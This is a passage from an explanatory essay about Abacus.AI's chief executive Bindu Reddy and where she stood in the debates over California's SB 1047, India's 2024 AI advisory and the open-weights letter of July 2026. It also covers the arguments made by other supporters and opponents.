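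Open-source developers worried most about modified models. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot control how others use them, but the bill required it to take reasonable care to prevent both the original model and modified copies from causing catastrophes. Responsibility passed to whoever modified the model only if they spent more than $10 million doing so. A cautious company might therefore keep its weights private, and smaller developers would lose the models they build on. In a comment published with the *Open Letter* asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, Siddhartha Jain, a research scientist at Nvidia, warned that it would make releasing weights "far too risky" for large organisations.

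Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, raised a similar concern about the shutdown rule. She argued that few people would build on a model that its maker might have to switch off, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Jeremy Howard, who created a popular free course on deep learning, told the bill's authors that it would stifle open source and make AI less safe (Howard, 2024, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*).

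Supporters replied that the bill asked for little new. In a statement copied on the Longterm Wiki, Wiener's side said it only asked large laboratories to do the safety testing they had already promised. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to House Democrats who opposed the bill, traces those promises to the voluntary commitments companies had made to the White House. LeCun had praised the same commitments in the Senate in 2023. This was consistent with opposing the bill, since a voluntary promise doesn't expose a company to a lawsuit.

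Wiener also accepted amendments, including one that limited the shutdown rule to copies the developer controlled, which largely answered Li's point. Four weeks after the bill passed, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) still listed the scope of the "kill switch" and which developers the bill covered among the things opponents got wrong. But the duty of care over modified copies remained, so the liability objection still had some force for any company planning to release a very large open model.

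Abacus.AI was not such a company. A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Smaug-72B, a model from Reddy's company Abacus.AI, is based on Qwen-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and which Alibaba trained on about three trillion tokens. Training a model of that size on that many tokens takes roughly 1.3 × 10^24 operations, just over 1 per cent of SB 1047's threshold. The bill would have affected Abacus.AI only indirectly, if firms such as Meta had stopped releasing the models it adapts and sells. Reddy therefore had a weaker reason to oppose the bill than Meta did.

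### Who opposed the bill in public

By mid-September 2024 the *Open Letter* had 228 listed signatories. They included LeCun, who signed as a professor at New York University, and Guillaume Verdon, the e/acc founder known as Beff Jezos, along with two partners at Andreessen's firm. Neither Reddy nor anyone else from Abacus.AI appears on the list.

Her absence from the signatories is little evidence of her opinion. The organisers were still adding names, and Ng, Howard and Andreessen are missing too, although Ng's and Howard's views on the bill are clear. Her signature would not have shown which strand of the opposition she belonged to either. The signatories said that they were "all for thoughtful regulation" if it rested on evidence. In his own comment, Verdon warned that unclear rules would paralyse small start-ups, an argument any business lobby might have made, and did not mention entropy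 or the will of the universe.

The executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models above the same 10^26 threshold. On 3 November, a group of academics, investors and heads of AI start-ups wrote to the Biden administration that the order could hold back innovation, and asked for rules that left room for open-source AI (*The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI*, 2024). It isn't known whether Reddy signed the letter.

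Ng's opposition is much easier to follow because he published it under his own name while the bill was moving through the legislature. In *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he argued that lawmakers should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. He said he would welcome a ban on non-consensual deepfake pornography, standards for watermarking AI content, and more money for safety research. After Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, Ng opened his next letter, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, with "We won!"

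Newsom's explanation resembled Ng's argument. He objected that the bill applied to models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. But he added that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, a reason for wider rules that Ng had not offered. Many other people had also told the governor to regulate uses, so the resemblance doesn't show that he got the idea from Ng.

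Li's influence is clearer. She criticised the bill in public, and on the day of the veto Newsom announced that she would help California design better safeguards. Large companies could appeal to lawmakers directly, without relying on public argument. Meta, Microsoft and Google sent them long letters, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Mozilla (2024) submitted comments with Hugging Face and the open-source research group EleutherAI.

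Reddy isn't known to have used any of these routes, and Mowshowitz's newsletter, which covered the bill at length, didn't clearly give her another. A partial search of the newsletter found only one quotation of her, in *AI #11* from May 2023, where she says that Google's chatbot Bard seems to have overtaken GPT-4. It shows that Mowshowitz was willing to quote her posts about a product in a widely read newsletter on AI policy.

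### The post about India

Reddy appears to have said nothing about regulation except in March 2024. Users of Google's Gemini chatbot had received the answer that some experts described Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies as fascist, and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister, accused Google of breaking Indian law. In an advisory on 1 March, his ministry told technology companies to get the government's permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users, and gave them fifteen days to report on what they had done.

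Reddy wrote on X on 3 March, "India just kissed its future goodbye!" She said that every company deploying a generative model now needed approval, even for "a 7b open source model", which has seven billion parameters and is small enough to run on a good home computer. In a further part of the post, quoted by the Indian news site The Wire, she predicted forms in triplicate and "a dozen hoops to jump through", and continued, "This is how monopolies thrive, countries decay and consumers suffer!" She thought that monopolies, nepotism and bureaucracy already dominated India and that the rule would make matters worse.

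She overstated the rule, which covered only under-tested or unreliable models. But nobody had defined those terms, and the ministry hadn't published the advisory, so a company with a small open model couldn't be sure it was exempt. The advisory's legal basis was also unclear, and the lawyer Apar Gupta publicly asked the minister which law allowed him to issue it.

The post got 954 reposts, according to SuperX, or about 19 for every hundred likes, a higher rate than for the cat video or her defence of Musk. It soon reached the Indian press. Besides The Wire, Hindustan Times' *AI advisory not applicable to startups?* quoted her, alongside Aravind Srinivas, the head of the AI search company Perplexity, who called the advisory a "bad move by India".

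Reddy posted in the early hours of 4 March, Indian time. Later that day, Chandrasekhar announced on X that only large platforms, not start-ups, would need permission. On 15 March the ministry dropped the approval requirement altogether. Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout* links the reversal to criticism from founders on X.

Reddy got the result she wanted within two weeks, but she was one of many people asking for it. Neither Inc42 nor a second Hindustan Times story, *AI advisory is only for significant platforms, says MoS IT Rajeev Chandrasekhar*, is known to quote her. Both quote Srinivas and Pratik Desai, whose start-up makes AI tools for Indian farmers. Desai called the news "demotivating" after four years of work. His complaint was probably harder for an Indian minister to ignore, because he could point to a product that farmers might lose. Start-ups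 were also making Reddy's point about monopolies. *India's Nimble AI Approach*, an analysis from the Singapore research institute ISAS, reports their warning that the rule would favour bigger firms that could afford the paperwork. No known source shows Chandrasekhar answering or mentioning Reddy.

The post is still the best evidence of what Reddy thinks about AI regulation. She objected that officials would be slow and that the rule would protect large companies from competitors. Andreessen and LeCun had made a similar argument about regulatory capture the year before. Martin Casado of Andreessen's firm reacted to the same advisory with "What a travesty". But Reddy didn't argue that people have a duty to accelerate AI, and she didn't say whether advanced AI is dangerous.

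Reddy's post about India's advisory can't substitute for her missing opinion of SB 1047, because the two measures differed. The advisory required companies to ask permission, and she read it as applying to small models. SB 1047 had no such requirement, and a seven-billion-parameter model trained on two trillion tokens would have used less than a thousandth of the computation needed to fall under it. Someone could think India's rule absurd and still support SB 1047. Given her business and her remarks about open models, Reddy probably opposed both, but that is a guess.

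### The open-weights letter of July 2026

Two years later the argument had moved to Washington. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models that Reddy recommends, had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the products of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Trump administration was considering restrictions. On 24 July a group of technology companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, urging the administration not to impose them. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) lists 235 eventual corporate signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation. Willison says Microsoft organised the letter, while Masnick (2026), in Techdirt's *open weights*, says Nvidia did. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, after people noticed they were missing.

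The signatories argued that closing a model does not by itself make it safe, because attackers can breach it and it can fail in ways that outsiders don't see. If a few companies control the most capable models, they argued, each one becomes a single point of failure. They also argued, as LeCun had in 2023, that openness lets more people find and fix flaws. The signatories defended distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, as an ordinary and legitimate technique.

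Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. But he disagreed with the letter on two points. He didn't accept that openness in itself makes AI safer, because developers find it hard to put guardrails on open models or monitor their use (*Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*, 2026). He also wanted the government to crack down on industrial-scale distillation, as well as keep advanced chips from authoritarian states and require safety tests for all powerful models, open or closed (*Anthropic Rejects Open-Weight AI Ban, Focuses on Safety*, 2026).

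Masnick accused Anthropic in a headline of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". The charge is fair on distillation, since Anthropic sells the kind of model that competitors would like to copy, but less fair on testing, because the tests would also apply to Anthropic's own models.

Press accounts name only the best-known signatories, and Abacus.AI is not among them. The full list would show whether it is one of the 235. SuperX's record of Reddy's posts ends before the dispute began. She probably commented on it in July, since she had called herself an "open source AI zealot" in June.

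Reddy had something to lose from a ban on Chinese models. Harry Godfrey, who runs a trade group for start-ups, said a ban would threaten the existence of "hundreds of companies that utilize a variety of open-source models", a description that fits Abacus.AI. In GeekWire's *Bindu Reddy, CEO of Abacus.AI*, a contributed interview from earlier in 2026, she had advised businesses to try Kimi for coding, DeepSeek for everyday work and Qwen as a base for their own models, all of which a ban would have ruled out. She predicted that open models would match Anthropic's Opus 4.5 within six months, and Kimi K3 suggests she was about right. But she also told businesses not to rely entirely on either open or closed models.

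Even if Abacus.AI had signed the open-weights letter, that would not have made Reddy an accelerationist, because a senior figure at a company that defends open models may still want a way to slow AI development. OpenAI signed the letter only days before 28 July, when 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international work on ways to slow the automated development of AI, should that become necessary. Willison lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among those employees.
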